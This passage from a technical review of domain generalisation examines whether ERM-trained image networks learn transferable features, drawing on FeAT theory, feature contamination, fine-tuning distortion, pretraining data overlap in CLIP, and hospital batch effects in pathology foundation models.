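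They also raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 40.4% to 83.2%, using a variant with four tuned settings. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.3% on the same task by freezing the ERM features and retraining only the last layer on balanced data. The neglected feature was therefore still available to a new last layer on CelebA.

*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) studied networks on images with controlled colour, shape and texture. According to the summary by Shah and colleagues, training can increase reliance on useful features already partly decodable from the untrained network, and suppress reliance on features that are uninformative or correlated with others. Since even random weights encode some features well enough for a classifier to partly recover them, the difference between an unused feature being absent and being ignored may be a matter of degree.

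### One core and one spurious direction

None of these results directly compares a core feature with a spurious one across domains. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, the paper that introduced FeAT, does so in a simplified version of ColoredMNIST. An input consists of two patches. One is pure noise, and the other is

x_1 = y·s·v_1 + y·c·v_2

where v_1 is the core direction, v_2 the spurious direction, and the two are at right angles. The sign s is +1 if the core feature agrees with the label y and −1 if it does not, and c plays the same part for the spurious feature. The core feature disagrees with the label with probability α in every domain. The spurious feature disagrees with probability β_e, which depends on the domain e. Setting α = 0.25 and β = 0.1 and 0.2 reproduces the percentages of ColoredMNIST, with shape as the core feature and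 colour as the spurious one.

The network is a small convolutional one, with a group of m filters for each class. Its output is f = F_{+1} − F_{−1}, where

F_j(x) = (1/m) Σ_r [ψ(w_{j,r}·x_1) + ψ(w_{j,r}·x_2)]

Here w_{j,r} is a filter and ψ is the activation function. Training changes the filters but not the output weights, which stay at 1/m and −1/m. The main theorem also sets ψ(u) = u, so the network is linear in its input.

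The proof follows how much of v_1 and v_2 each filter contains. At every step of ERM, the core component grows by

(η/m) Σ_e (1/n_e) Σ_i s_i / (1 + exp(y_i f(x_i)))

where η is the step size and n_e the number of examples in domain e. The formula for the spurious component has c_i in place of s_i. At the start, all outputs are close to zero and every example has the same influence. The core component then grows in proportion to 1 − 2α, the average of s, and the spurious one in proportion to 1 − 2β, with β averaged over the domains. With the ColoredMNIST percentages, these speeds are 0.5 for shape and 0.7 for colour.

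The theorem assumes enough data, small starting weights and little noise. Under these conditions, both components grow and converge, and the spurious one grows faster at every step if it correlates more strongly with the label. Because the network is linear, the end point is easy to calculate. The weights on shape and colour approach 1.10 and 1.73, the same weights as a source-only classifier had in the worked ColoredMNIST example.

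The FeAT paper uses this to reconcile the two sides of the debate. ERM fails on the target because colour outweighs shape, but it has also learned shape, which the paper says is why refitting the last layer on unbiased data works so well. The account also predicts that ERM features should be poor when shape is only weakly correlated with the label. If shape agreed with the label only 55% of the time, its initial speed would be 0.1 against 0.7 for colour, and a network trained for a limited time might hardly learn it.

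The claim about the last layer doesn't follow from the theorem, however. With a linear activation, each training step changes every filter by the same amount, apart from the sign that depends on its class. Unless one counts the small random starting weights, all the hidden units end up computing the same number, up to scale and sign. With the final weights above, its possible values are:

| Label that shape indicates | Label that colour indicates | Value of the hidden units |
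|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2.8 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.6 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.6 |
| −1 | −1 | −2.8 |

The label that shape indicates alternates as the value falls, so no single threshold can recover that label in all four cases. A new last layer could do better only by using the differences between the random starting weights, which an untrained network also has. The theorem therefore shows that shape affects the features, but not that training has made shape available to a linear classifier. Kirichenko and colleagues recovered shape from trained networks by retraining on a balanced set of coloured digits. Non-linear activations probably contribute to this result, because they allow filters to develop differently.

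An appendix extends the analysis to non-linear activations, using an earlier result that wide two-layer networks behave almost like linear models early in training. The extension is a sketch, uses a different loss, and covers only that early phase, before filters have had much time to specialise.

In the model, the core and spurious features are also equally easy to learn. Each is a single direction with a direct correlation to the label, so both start to grow at once. In Shah and colleagues' example, the complex coordinate determines the label but has zero correlation with it, because its values of −1 and +1 cancel out. Gradient descent therefore gives it almost no initial push, while giving the simple coordinate a strong one. The conclusion that ERM learns both kinds of feature thus depends on the core feature having a direct correlation that gradient descent can pick up early. The FeAT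 paper lists feature difficulty and network capacity as factors outside its analysis.

### What the IRM penalty adds

The same model shows what happens when researchers train the whole network with the practical version of IRM, called IRMv1. It adds the penalty λ Σ_e C_e² to the ERM loss, where

C_e = average over domain e of −m / (1 + exp(m))

and m = y·f(x) as before. C_e is the rate at which the loss in domain e would change if one scaled up all the network's outputs. It is negative if the network is underconfident in that domain, positive if it is overconfident, and zero if its overall level of confidence is right.

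C_e is also zero in every domain if the network always outputs zero. The FeAT paper proves that a sufficiently strong penalty, applied from the start, leads to this solution. The penalty becomes very small while both the core and the spurious components stay negligible, so the network learns no features. The theorem holds for any number of source domains, so adding more does not help.

IRMv1 has a different outcome when it starts from a fully trained ERM network. With the ColoredMNIST percentages, C_e is about −0.06 in the domain where colour matches the label 90% of the time and +0.06 in the domain where it matches 80% of the time. Putting less weight on colour and more on shape brings both values closer to zero, and the paper proves that the next IRMv1 step changes the weights in this way. This fits the experimental finding that IRM's success depends heavily on how long the network was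 first trained with ERM.

The paper shows that if ERM has learned the spurious direction but almost none of the core one, the next IRMv1 step reduces the core component further. It concludes that methods like IRMv1 rarely learn new features and mainly amplify core features that ERM has already learned well.

Both results about starting from ERM cover only one training step, and the second depends on how close ERM is to convergence. In the linear model with unlimited data, if the weight on shape is still zero, the penalty discourages learning shape while the weight on colour is below about 1.55, but slightly encourages it once that weight approaches its final value of 1.73. IRM could therefore still improve a poorly learned feature. In the paper's ColoredMNIST experiments, IRM did better when it could change the ERM features than when they were frozen.

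The FeAT paper also uses the theorem to explain why accuracy on source and target domains only sometimes rises together. If the core feature predicts the label better than the spurious one, fitting the source data more closely means relying more on the core feature, which also helps on the target, but if the spurious feature predicts better, a closer fit can lower target accuracy. This may partly explain the trade-off that Teney and colleagues found on Camelyon17. But they varied only the last layer on frozen features, so their result doesn't test the theorem's account of how features develop.

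### Background features that predict nothing

In all the work above, the unwanted feature helps to predict the training labels. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, show that a network can also learn background features that have no correlation with the label. In their model, an input is

x = Σ_core y·z_j·m_j + Σ_background z_j·m_j

where the directions m_j are all at right angles and each strength z_j is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The core terms change sign with the label y, and the background terms do not. The core features determine the label perfectly, so the network has no need for the background. In the target domain, the background strengths lie between −1 and 0 instead, while the core features stay the same.

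The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, each with an output weight that stays fixed at a small positive or negative value. Contamination arises in three steps:

1. By chance, some hidden units initially respond a little more to one class than to the other. Training strengthens this preference until many units are on for nearly all examples of one class and off for nearly all examples of the other.
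2. An example can change a unit's weights only if the unit is on. The examples from the unit's own class push its weights towards the background features they contain. Examples from the other class would push the opposite way, but the unit is off for them.
3. The unit therefore accumulates background along with the core features, even though the background is equally common in both classes.

For a unit that prefers one class, the push towards background feature j is proportional to

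E[(1[own class] − 1[other class]) · 1[unit is on] · z_j]

Suppose z_j averages 0.5 and whether the unit is on doesn't depend on z_j. If the unit is on for 90% of its own class and 20% of the other, the push is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.175. In a linear network, units are effectively always on, so both percentages are 100 and the push is zero. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues prove that the background contribution becomes comparable to that of the core features in the ReLU network, while the background weights in the linear network stay about as small as they were at the start.

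They also prove that the ReLU network reaches almost zero loss on the source domain but a substantial loss on the target. This happens even with weight decay, which one might expect to remove useless background weights, and without any spurious correlation. A method that only detects features whose relation to the label changes between domains would therefore miss the problem.

Simulations suggest that contamination doesn't depend on the exact assumptions. It also appeared with three other activation functions and with a non-linear relation between core features and label. It appeared too when both layers were trained with a different optimiser, so training the output weights together with the features on source data does not prevent it.

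### Could a new last layer undo the mixing?

Take the simplest case, with one kind of unit for each class. Suppose that the core features contribute +1 to a unit's input for its own class and −1 for the other, and that the background contributes b to both kinds of unit. For an example of class A, the units give:

| Background contribution b | Unit for class A | Unit for class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (source domain) | 1.5 | 0 |
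| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

For class B, the two columns swap. In the second row, the difference between the units is smaller than in the source domain but still has the right sign, so the original last layer would classify every example correctly. Tripling that layer's weights would restore the original margin. In the third row, both units are off for every class, so no last layer could use them to tell the classes apart.

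The theorem doesn't determine which of these cases applies, because it gives the core and background contributions only up to constant and logarithmic factors. It also measures failure by the hinge loss, max(1 − y·f(x), 0), which is positive even for a correct prediction if the output is small. If the output in the second row were the difference between the units, the loss would be 0.5 at 100% accuracy. A substantial target loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network makes many mistakes.

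Real networks have many units with different mixtures of core and background. If enough of them stay on, a last layer can subtract one mixture from another to cancel the background, but it cannot recover what is lost in the units that switch off. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that the core features still span a subspace free of background and that confining training to this subspace might help, but they leave open how to find it without knowing the features in advance. They don't test an oracle probe or balanced retraining, so whether a new last layer can undo contamination in practice is also open.

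### Networks trained to copy CLIP

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues motivate their theory with an experiment on CLIP, an image model that OpenAI pretrained on a very large collection of captioned pictures. Its features work unusually well on new kinds of images. The experiment tests whether an ordinary network can acquire such features if its training target is the good representation itself instead of class labels:

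1. Take a CLIP network as the teacher, and a student with the same architecture but random weights.
2. Train the student on ImageNet photographs to reproduce the teacher's features, by minimising the average squared distance between the two.
3. Freeze both networks and fit a new last layer on each, using labelled ImageNet photographs.
4. Measure accuracy on ordinary ImageNet test images and on five test sets with other kinds of images, such as sketches and unusual photographs.

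Since step 3 uses no target labels, this is a source-only test. The last two columns show the average over the five shifted test sets:

| Architecture | CLIP, ImageNet | Student, ImageNet | CLIP, shifted | Student, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70.4% | 69.9% | 39.4% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 72.3% | 72.3% | 45.3% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-50x4 | 76.2% | 76.3% | 51.5% | 41.4% |
| ResNet-50x16 | 80.2% | 79.7% | 60.6% | 48.3% |
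| Vision transformer | 79.4% | 73.6% | 57.6% | 37.1% |

The four ResNet students match their teachers on ImageNet but are 8 to 12 points behind on the shifted images. They still do better there than standard networks with the same ImageNet accuracy, closing about half of the robustness gap between standard networks and CLIP. The vision transformer result is harder to interpret because its student is already 6 points behind on ImageNet.

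The losses depend strongly on the type of shift. For the ResNet-50, the student is only 1 point behind on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected in much the same way as the originals. It is 11 points behind on sketches and 13 on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of the same objects.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain the difference, because any such correlations in CLIP's features should affect both teacher and student. But the student may use shortcuts of its own to copy those features. If CLIP has a feature that responds to the shape of a dog, and most dogs in ImageNet have fur, the student can predict much of that feature from the texture of fur. It would then fail on line drawings that its teacher recognises.

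The students may also do poorly because their training data lacks variation. A student trained only on photographs, like a last layer fitted only on source data, can learn little about how to treat pencil strokes. Contamination may contribute to the poor results, but the experiment doesn't separate it from the other possible causes.

The authors ran the same procedure on three more datasets. For iWildCam, the teacher was a ResNet-50 that they had pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, because it already generalised well enough there. For DomainNet, they used 40 of the 345 classes and hid the sketches. The figures are F1 scores for iWildCam and accuracies for the others:

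| Dataset | Teacher, source | Student, source | Teacher, target | Student, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 49.3% | 32.3% | 32.5% | 13.8% |
| DomainNet | 87.0% | 77.9% | 82.6% | 64.8% |
| Camelyon17 | 98.2% | 98.3% | 92.9% | 89.8% |

The students close less of the robustness gap on iWildCam and DomainNet than on ImageNet. This is partly because they didn't learn to copy their teachers' features well, as they also perform far worse than their teachers on the source domains.

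The result on Camelyon17 was nearly the opposite. The student started from random weights and was trained only on slides from the three source hospitals, yet a last layer fitted on data from those hospitals reached 89.8% at the test hospital. In studies that trained ordinary ERM networks from scratch, they scored between 70% and 74% there. The comparison isn't exact, because those networks were DenseNets and the student was a vision transformer. But it suggests that the source slides contain enough variation to learn features that transfer to the test hospital, and that training on tumour labels alone doesn't reliably produce them.

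To look for contamination in deep networks, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measured how much more strongly each unit activates for its top class than for the average class. This difference was larger in the students than in untrained networks, and it shrank on shifted images, as their theory predicts. However, the vision transformer and the later parts of the ResNet-50 activated unequally across classes even before training. The researchers also added red borders, unrelated to the label, to CIFAR-10 images and found that the trained network's filters had picked up different colours. This is evidence that real networks can learn irrelevant background, but it doesn't show how much accuracy they lose as a result.

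### Where the proofs stop short of real networks

The ERM theorem in the FeAT paper and the contamination theorem make different simplifying assumptions. The ERM theorem assumes a linear activation, which makes background unrelated to the label cancel out, so it could not have revealed contamination. The contamination theorem assumes there are no spurious correlations, to isolate the effect of contamination. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results extend to cases where some background features are spurious, but neither theorem predicts how much spurious correlations and contamination each contribute to the errors of a network trained on photographs.

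A model with a single hidden layer also excludes much of what the experiments found, including the loss of information between layers that Uselis and Oh found in some ResNets. The model also assumes that the core features lie in directions orthogonal to everything else. In a photograph, the network must first build a representation of shape from edges and textures that the background also contains. The theorems can't show whether a deep network will learn to do this.

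Both analyses keep the output weights fixed and start from random weights, so they don't give an accuracy for any of the four last-layer tests or cover the pretrained networks on which Rosenfeld and colleagues based their claim. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on sufficiently diverse data leaves background features in the representation but makes them linear. A last layer could then subtract them.

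As preliminary evidence, they trained linear classifiers to identify which PACS domain an image came from. The error was 0.06% and 0.19% with features from two CLIP networks, and 1.02% with features from an ERM network. CLIP features separate the domains more cleanly, but the classifier using ERM features was still right about 99% of the time. Differences in how well the features separate the domains are therefore unlikely to explain, on their own, the gap in accuracy on the hidden sketches. The CLIP ResNet-50 scored 85.7% there with a last layer trained only on the source domains, while the ERM network scored 76.5%.

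## How pretraining and fine-tuning change the answer

A pretrained network learns its features in two stages, pretraining and fine-tuning, and only fine-tuning is ERM on the task. Rosenfeld and colleagues used pretrained networks, as did most tests of balanced retraining, whereas the poor ERM results on Camelyon17 came from networks that started from random weights. Pretraining accounts for much of the positive results, since ImageNet features without fine-tuning did nearly as well as ERM features on Office-Home's Art domain and on Waterbirds, though not on CelebA.

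Fine-tuning can also make pretrained features work worse on a new domain.

### Frozen features compared with fine-tuned ones

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, adapted pretrained networks to six image tasks and tested them on ten shifted datasets. They compared three methods, all of which used only source labels:

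1. Freeze the pretrained features and fit a last layer.
2. Attach a random last layer and train the whole network. This is ordinary fine-tuning by ERM.
3. Fit a last layer on the frozen features first, then train the whole network from there.

On new data from the source distributions, average accuracy was 82.9% with frozen features, 85.1% with ordinary fine-tuning and 85.7% with the last layer fitted first. The order was different on shifted data:

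| Shift | Frozen features | Ordinary fine-tuning | Last layer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: sketches to photographs, clip art and paintings | 79.7% | 55.5% | 80.7% |
| FMoW: North America to Africa and Europe | 36.6% | 32.0% | 36.8% |
| Living-17: new kinds of the same animals | 82.2% | 77.8% | 82.6% |
| Entity-30: new kinds of the same objects | 63.2% | 60.7% | 62.3% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL, a similar dataset | 85.1% | 82.4% | 90.7% |
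| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a close imitation | 82.7% | 92.3% | 93.5% |
| Average over all ten shifts | 66.2% | 59.3% | 68.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning scored 2 points higher than frozen features on the source distributions but 7 points lower on shifted data. Most of that deficit came from three test sets. Fine-tuning was 24 points behind on DomainNet and 18 points behind on both ImageNet-R (renditions) and ImageNet-A (difficult photographs). It was ahead only on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely resemble their source datasets.

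The difference between the first and last columns is how much training on the task can add when it starts from a good last layer. On the first four shifts, this training changes accuracy by a point or less, so pretraining supplied nearly everything useful there. On the two CIFAR-10 shifts, it adds 6 and 11 points.

These networks had learned from unlabelled images or, for CLIP, from captioned pictures, while the ResNet-50 in Rosenfeld and colleagues' 2022 experiment had learned from ImageNet's class labels. Frozen features also need to be good to beat fine-tuning on shifted data. When Kumar and colleagues replaced one self-supervised method, MoCo-v2, with its weaker predecessor, fine-tuning could do better.

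### Why features change in some directions only

A random last layer makes large errors at first. Gradient descent reduces these errors by changing the last layer and the features at the same time, but it only changes how the features respond to the kinds of input in the source data. Kumar and colleagues analyse this in a network with two linear layers, and a version with a single feature is small enough to solve by hand.

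Suppose the correct rule is y = 1.2x1 + 1.6x2. The network computes one feature, b1·x1 + b2·x2, and multiplies it by a last-layer weight v. Pretraining has found b1 = 0.6 and b2 = 0.8, so the network only needs v = 2 to match the rule. In the source domain x2 is always zero, and in the target domain x1 is always zero.

For one example, the gradient of the squared error with respect to b_j is

2 · (prediction − y) · v · x_j

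Since x2 is zero in all the source data, b2 never changes. Meanwhile b1 and v grow together, and with very small training steps the difference v² − b1² stays constant. If v starts at zero, the result is:

| Training method | b1 | b2 | v | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.60 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Whole network | 1.18 | 0.80 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 0.81 |

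Both methods fit the source data perfectly, but the fine-tuned network predicts only half the correct value in the target domain. Fine-tuning fit the source data partly by changing b1 instead of v, and b1 has no effect on target inputs. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Starting full fine-tuning at v = 2 prevents it, because the error is already zero and the parameters don't change.

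Here too, whether the features look good enough depends on the test. A probe fitted only to the target would set v = 2 on the fine-tuned feature and predict the target perfectly. An oracle probe that weights both domains equally would set v to about 1.33 and make errors in both. With 2,048 features instead of one, a last layer that works in every domain is more likely to exist. DomainBed's ERM networks also begin fine-tuning with a random last layer, so some of the 10 to 15 points that Rosenfeld and colleagues gained with target labels may have come from correcting this kind of mismatch.

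The general theorem covers networks with many features, source inputs that fill only part of the input space, and target inputs that reach outside it. As the pretrained features approach perfection, the target error of frozen features becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning. This holds at every moment of training, so stopping early doesn't solve the problem. Fine-tuning also did worse in the experiments, averaging 61.3% accuracy on shifted data against 67.1% for frozen features, even when Kumar and colleagues used target labels to choose the step size and stopping time.

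The direct evidence for distortion in real networks is weaker. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of source images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of target images by 0.0167. Source features moved more, as the theory predicts, but in the theory the features of inputs unlike the training data would not move at all, and here they moved almost as far as the source features. Fitting the last layer first reduced both distances to about 0.001. This step may help simply because it keeps the network close to its pretrained state, however the features would otherwise have moved.

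### Features that fine-tuning suppresses

Fine-tuning might also weaken features that are little use on the source data. Zhao, Zhang and Chen (2024) call these silent features in *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization*. In their example, a network learns to recognise basketballs mainly by colour, because colour works well in photographs. But colour is useless in sketches, where the ball's texture helps more.

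When Zhao and colleagues started ERM from a ResNet-50 pretrained with SwAV, a contrastive method, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 1.2 points lower than with ordinary supervised pretraining. This was puzzling because contrastive pretraining should help on new domains. It teaches a network to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image and different features to different images, so the network has to learn details that distinguish images within a class. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning with class labels suppresses these details.

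They model this with two groups of features, both normally distributed around a mean that depends on the label. The dominant features behave the same way in every domain. The means of the silent features are multiplied by a factor γ in the target domain. For a last layer fitted on source data, accuracy in the target domain is

F( (w_d²D² + γ·w_s²S²) / (σ·√(w_d²D² + w_s²S²)) )

where F is the cumulative normal distribution, D and S are the strengths of the dominant and silent features, and σ is the noise. The factors w_d and w_s lie between 0 and 1 and describe how much of each group the network has kept.

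With D = 1, S = 0.5 and σ = 1, the formula gives these accuracies:

| Domain | Silent features kept | Silent features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Source (γ = 1) | 86.8% | 84.1% |
| Target, silent features stronger (γ = 3) | 94.1% | 84.1% |
| Target, silent features useless (γ = 0) | 81.4% | 84.1% |
| Target, silent features reversed (γ = −1) | 74.9% | 84.1% |

Removing the silent features helps if γ is below about 0.47. Methods such as IRM remove them, which in effect guards against the worst case. Zhao and colleagues consider this too cautious because they don't expect such features to reverse their meaning in most real datasets.

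The theorem shows when suppression would be harmful, but it assumes that suppression occurs. In the first row, the silent features also raise accuracy on the source data, so an ideal run of ERM would keep them. Fine-tuning must lose them for some other reason, such as limited training or other features that make them redundant. The 1.2-point drop could also mean that SwAV's features suit these tasks slightly less well from the start. Probing the same features before and after fine-tuning would help distinguish these explanations.

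The STEP method fits the last layer first and then averages the network's weights during training. Its reported results are comparable to those of the best methods of the time. However, both techniques can help for other reasons, so the results support the idea of silent features only indirectly.

### Pretraining on slides from the test hospital

One comparison on Camelyon17 seems to show an enormous benefit from pretraining. It comes from Qu and Xie (2024), in *Connect Later*, who trained a DenseNet-121 in four ways:

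| Training method | Source hospitals | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.3% | 65.2% |
| Contrastive pretraining, then fine-tuning | 92.3% | 91.4% |
| ERM with stain augmentation | 96.7% | 90.5% |
| Contrastive pretraining, then fine-tuning with stain augmentation | 98.5% | 94.9% |

Pretraining appears to add 26 points, but the pretrained network had already seen images from the test hospital. The network came from *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021), which added unlabelled data to the WILDS benchmark. For Camelyon17, the paper's methods used unlabelled patches from the test hospital, of which the benchmark provides 600,030. These patches are not in the test set, but they reflect the hospital's staining and scanner. The comparison therefore tests adaptation to a known hospital rather than domain generalisation.

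The gain from pretraining also depends on the baseline. Sagawa and colleagues measured 70.8% for plain ERM and 82.0% for ERM with general image augmentation, which includes random colour changes. Their pretrained network, fine-tuned with the same augmentation, scored 91.4%, so pretraining gained about 9 points when both networks had the augmentation. Qu and Xie report the same source and target accuracies for their pretrained network as Sagawa and colleagues do. If they reused that result, the 26-point difference compares a network that had colour augmentation with one that didn't.

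Stain augmentation reached 90.5% with no pretraining and no images from the test hospital. This confirms, on the three-hospital split itself, that ERM can do well at a new hospital if its training patches vary enough in colour. Augmentation can improve the features too, so the result isn't evidence about the last layer.

Contrastive pretraining does not work this well everywhere. Sagawa and colleagues found that it raised accuracy in the worst region of FMoW only from 34.8% to 36.3%, even though it used unlabelled images from the target years. Training the whole network with labels for those images gave 58.7%. On iWildCam, where the unlabelled photographs came from cameras other than the target ones, the score fell from 32.2% to 29.0%. On the two text datasets, continuing a language model's pretraining on unlabelled comments or reviews made no clear difference.

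Qu and Xie's explanation depends on which images the pretraining method makes similar. If cropping or altering a tumour patch from one hospital can make it look like a tumour patch from another, the two hospitals' tumour patches become connected. Earlier theory predicts good transfer when images that differ only in domain, or only in class, are more strongly connected than images that differ in both.

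To estimate these connections, Qu and Xie trained classifiers to tell pairs of groups apart and used the error rate as the measure:

| Dataset | Different domain, same class | Same domain, different class | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 0.160 | 0.198 | 0.152 |
| iWildCam | 0.116 | 0.071 | 0.076 |

Camelyon17 meets the condition and iWildCam doesn't, which fits the results. But iWildCam misses it by only 0.005, and Camelyon17 meets one of its two parts by only 0.008, so the measurements only weakly support the explanation.

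The kind of pretraining also matters. On iWildCam, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with SwAV reached an F1 score of 31.2% after fine-tuning. A large vision transformer pretrained as part of CLIP reached 42.8%, while the same transformer without pretraining scored 7.8%. The last score is mainly evidence that a transformer this large learns poorly from iWildCam alone. The CLIP model's advantage over the ResNet-50 could come from CLIP's data, its captions or the larger network.

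### Unseen domains in the pretraining data

CLIP's features also do very well on drawings. In the DomainNet test by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, two of the larger CLIP networks scored 87.3% and 87.6% on the held-out sketches. But the web pictures that CLIP learned from include many sketches, so only the last layer was trained without them.

In 2023, Mayilvahanan and others removed training pictures that resembled the test images in several ImageNet variants, and CLIP still generalised well. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) points out that this removes near-copies of particular test images but leaves other pictures in the same style. A network that has never seen a particular sketch of a dog may still have learned from millions of other sketches.

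They therefore set out to remove the whole domain:

1. Label 19,000 web pictures by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous cases. Fine texture is the main sign of a natural image.
2. Train classifiers on 13,000 of these labels, and set their thresholds so that 98% of the pictures they select belong to the intended type.
3. Apply them to LAION-200M, a collection of 200 million captioned web pictures.
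4. Train CLIP from scratch on the 57 million pictures that the classifier selects as natural.

The resulting network did markedly worse on renditions than CLIP normally does. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that examples from the test domain explain a significant part of CLIP's performance, and that web-scale training creates only an "illusion" of out-of-distribution generalisation. "Illusion" is a little strong, because they also find that training on one of the two domains enables some generalisation to the other, so a network can recognise some drawings without having trained on any.

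By a strict count, at least 7.9% of LAION-200M, or about 16 million pictures, are renditions. The 2023 study's dataset, which excluded the near-copies, still contained at least 6.4% renditions. This explains why removing near-copies had so little effect.

At least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images are renditions, or 1.2% under a less strict threshold, which is between about 5,000 and 15,000 pictures. This matters for the original experiment of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet has already been trained on some drawings and paintings, though far fewer than CLIP, before it is tested on the "unseen" styles of PACS or DomainNet. DomainNet's domains are also mixed. At least 5% of the images in its photograph, clip-art, painting and infographic sets are of the wrong type, meaning renditions in the photograph set and photographs in the other three.

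*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, after its web-scale pretraining, reduced its accuracy more on datasets that were less like ImageNet. The paper also uses unlearning to make CLIP forget certain domains, which simulates domains it has never seen. This is a less certain test than training without the data, since traces of a forgotten domain may remain in the weights. The paper concludes that fine-tuning for truly new data needs different methods. It proposes training an extra output to recognise the domain, so that the network can separate domain information from class information instead of erasing it.

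CLIP's pretraining data included sketches. This makes no difference to someone who wants to sort sketches, but it matters when people use benchmark scores to predict performance on a kind of image that the pretraining data lacks, such as slides from a laboratory with its own staining procedure.

### How well pathology models encode the hospital

Pathology foundation models are large networks pretrained on many tissue slides, often from many hospitals. Most learned from unlabelled slides by self-supervision. Developers then freeze the features and fit a small classifier for each diagnostic task. Tests of these models therefore show what a last layer can do with frozen features in general, not what supervised ERM learns.

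Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, tested nine histopathology foundation models trained on up to 1.5 million slides. They fitted linear classifiers to predict which hospital or laboratory a patch came from, with each patient's patches kept entirely in either the training set or the test set. Accuracy was almost perfect for two Dutch hospitals in CAMELYON16, an earlier dataset of lymph node slides, and above 90% with most models for five sources of lung cancer slides. Stain normalisation lowered accuracy, but for most models it stayed above 97% on the lymph node slides and above 80% on the lung cancer slides.

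To measure the harm, they trained last layers to detect tumours on 30,000 patches from the two Dutch hospitals and changed how strongly hospital and tumour went together:

| Training set | Tumour share, first hospital | Tumour share, second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 83% | 17% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% |

The test set was always the reverse of the last row, with normal patches from the first hospital and tumour patches from the second. Accuracy was above 90% with the balanced training set. It dropped significantly with the third training set and fell below chance with the fourth, to under 20% for some models.

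This setup is like ColoredMNIST, with real tissue instead of digits and the hospital instead of colour. The features and test patches stay the same, so the entire drop comes from the data used to fit the last layer. The balanced result shows that the features contain the information needed to detect tumours at both hospitals. It doesn't show how well they would work at a third hospital, because the balanced training set included labelled slides from the first two.

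The drop with the third training set is more surprising than the collapse with the fourth, where the training data give no way to tell hospital and tumour apart. In the weighted vote from the ColoredMNIST example, a tumour feature that is right 90% of the time would get a weight of 2.20 and the hospital 1.61, so the vote should follow the tumour feature when the two disagree. But real patches differ in how clearly they show a tumour, and the hospital can still decide the prediction for unclear ones. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues suggest another reason: networks rely more on information that is easy to extract, and the directions in which the features vary most also separate the hospitals well.

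Newer models such as UNI and Virchow generally encoded which hospital an image came from more strongly than older ones, yet their tumour predictions held up slightly better with the second and third training sets. A classifier's accuracy at identifying the hospital from a model's features is therefore a poor measure of how much that information harms tumour prediction.

### Measuring the balance between biology and hospital

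de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed a different measure, the robustness index. For each patch, they find the 50 other patches with the most similar features. The index is

(neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same medical centre)

with both counts added up over all patches. A value above 1 means that cancer type shapes the neighbourhoods more than the centre does. Of ten models, only Virchow2 exceeded 1, with 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

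Medical centre was also linked to the mistakes of a classifier that assigns each patch the most common class among its nearest neighbours in feature space. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of the neighbours that caused a mistake would come from the same centre as the patch. Among the closest such neighbours in Phikon-v2, more than 95% did.

These results matter most for methods that rely on distances between features. A linear classifier can give a direction zero weight even if that direction dominates the distances. For example, using logistic regression, de Jong and colleagues predicted the cancer type with 83% accuracy from Phikon-v2's features and 75% from UNI2-h's, although UNI2-h has the better index. They doubt that such accuracy would hold at new centres, because every centre contributed patches to the training data.

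The two groups then worked together on PathoROB, a public benchmark introduced in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025). It covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, and all 20 models tested showed robustness deficits. In June 2026, when the study appeared in *Nature Communications*, the Berlin research institute BIFOLD reported that linear classifiers could identify the hospital from the models' features with 88 to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue in the training data.

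Larger models trained on more varied data did better, as did models that combine images with text reports. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a related benchmark for prostate cancer, PathoROB scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and had a correlation of 0.69 with the amount of training data. (PathoROB uses a revised index with a maximum of 1, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.) More pretraining data seems to help, but all 20 models still had the problem.

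Robustness also seems to be a fairly stable property of a model. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 models on three benchmarks with a new measure, and the rankings had a correlation of about 0.9. A developer can therefore learn something about a model's robustness before having any data from the hospital that will use it.

### What correction helps

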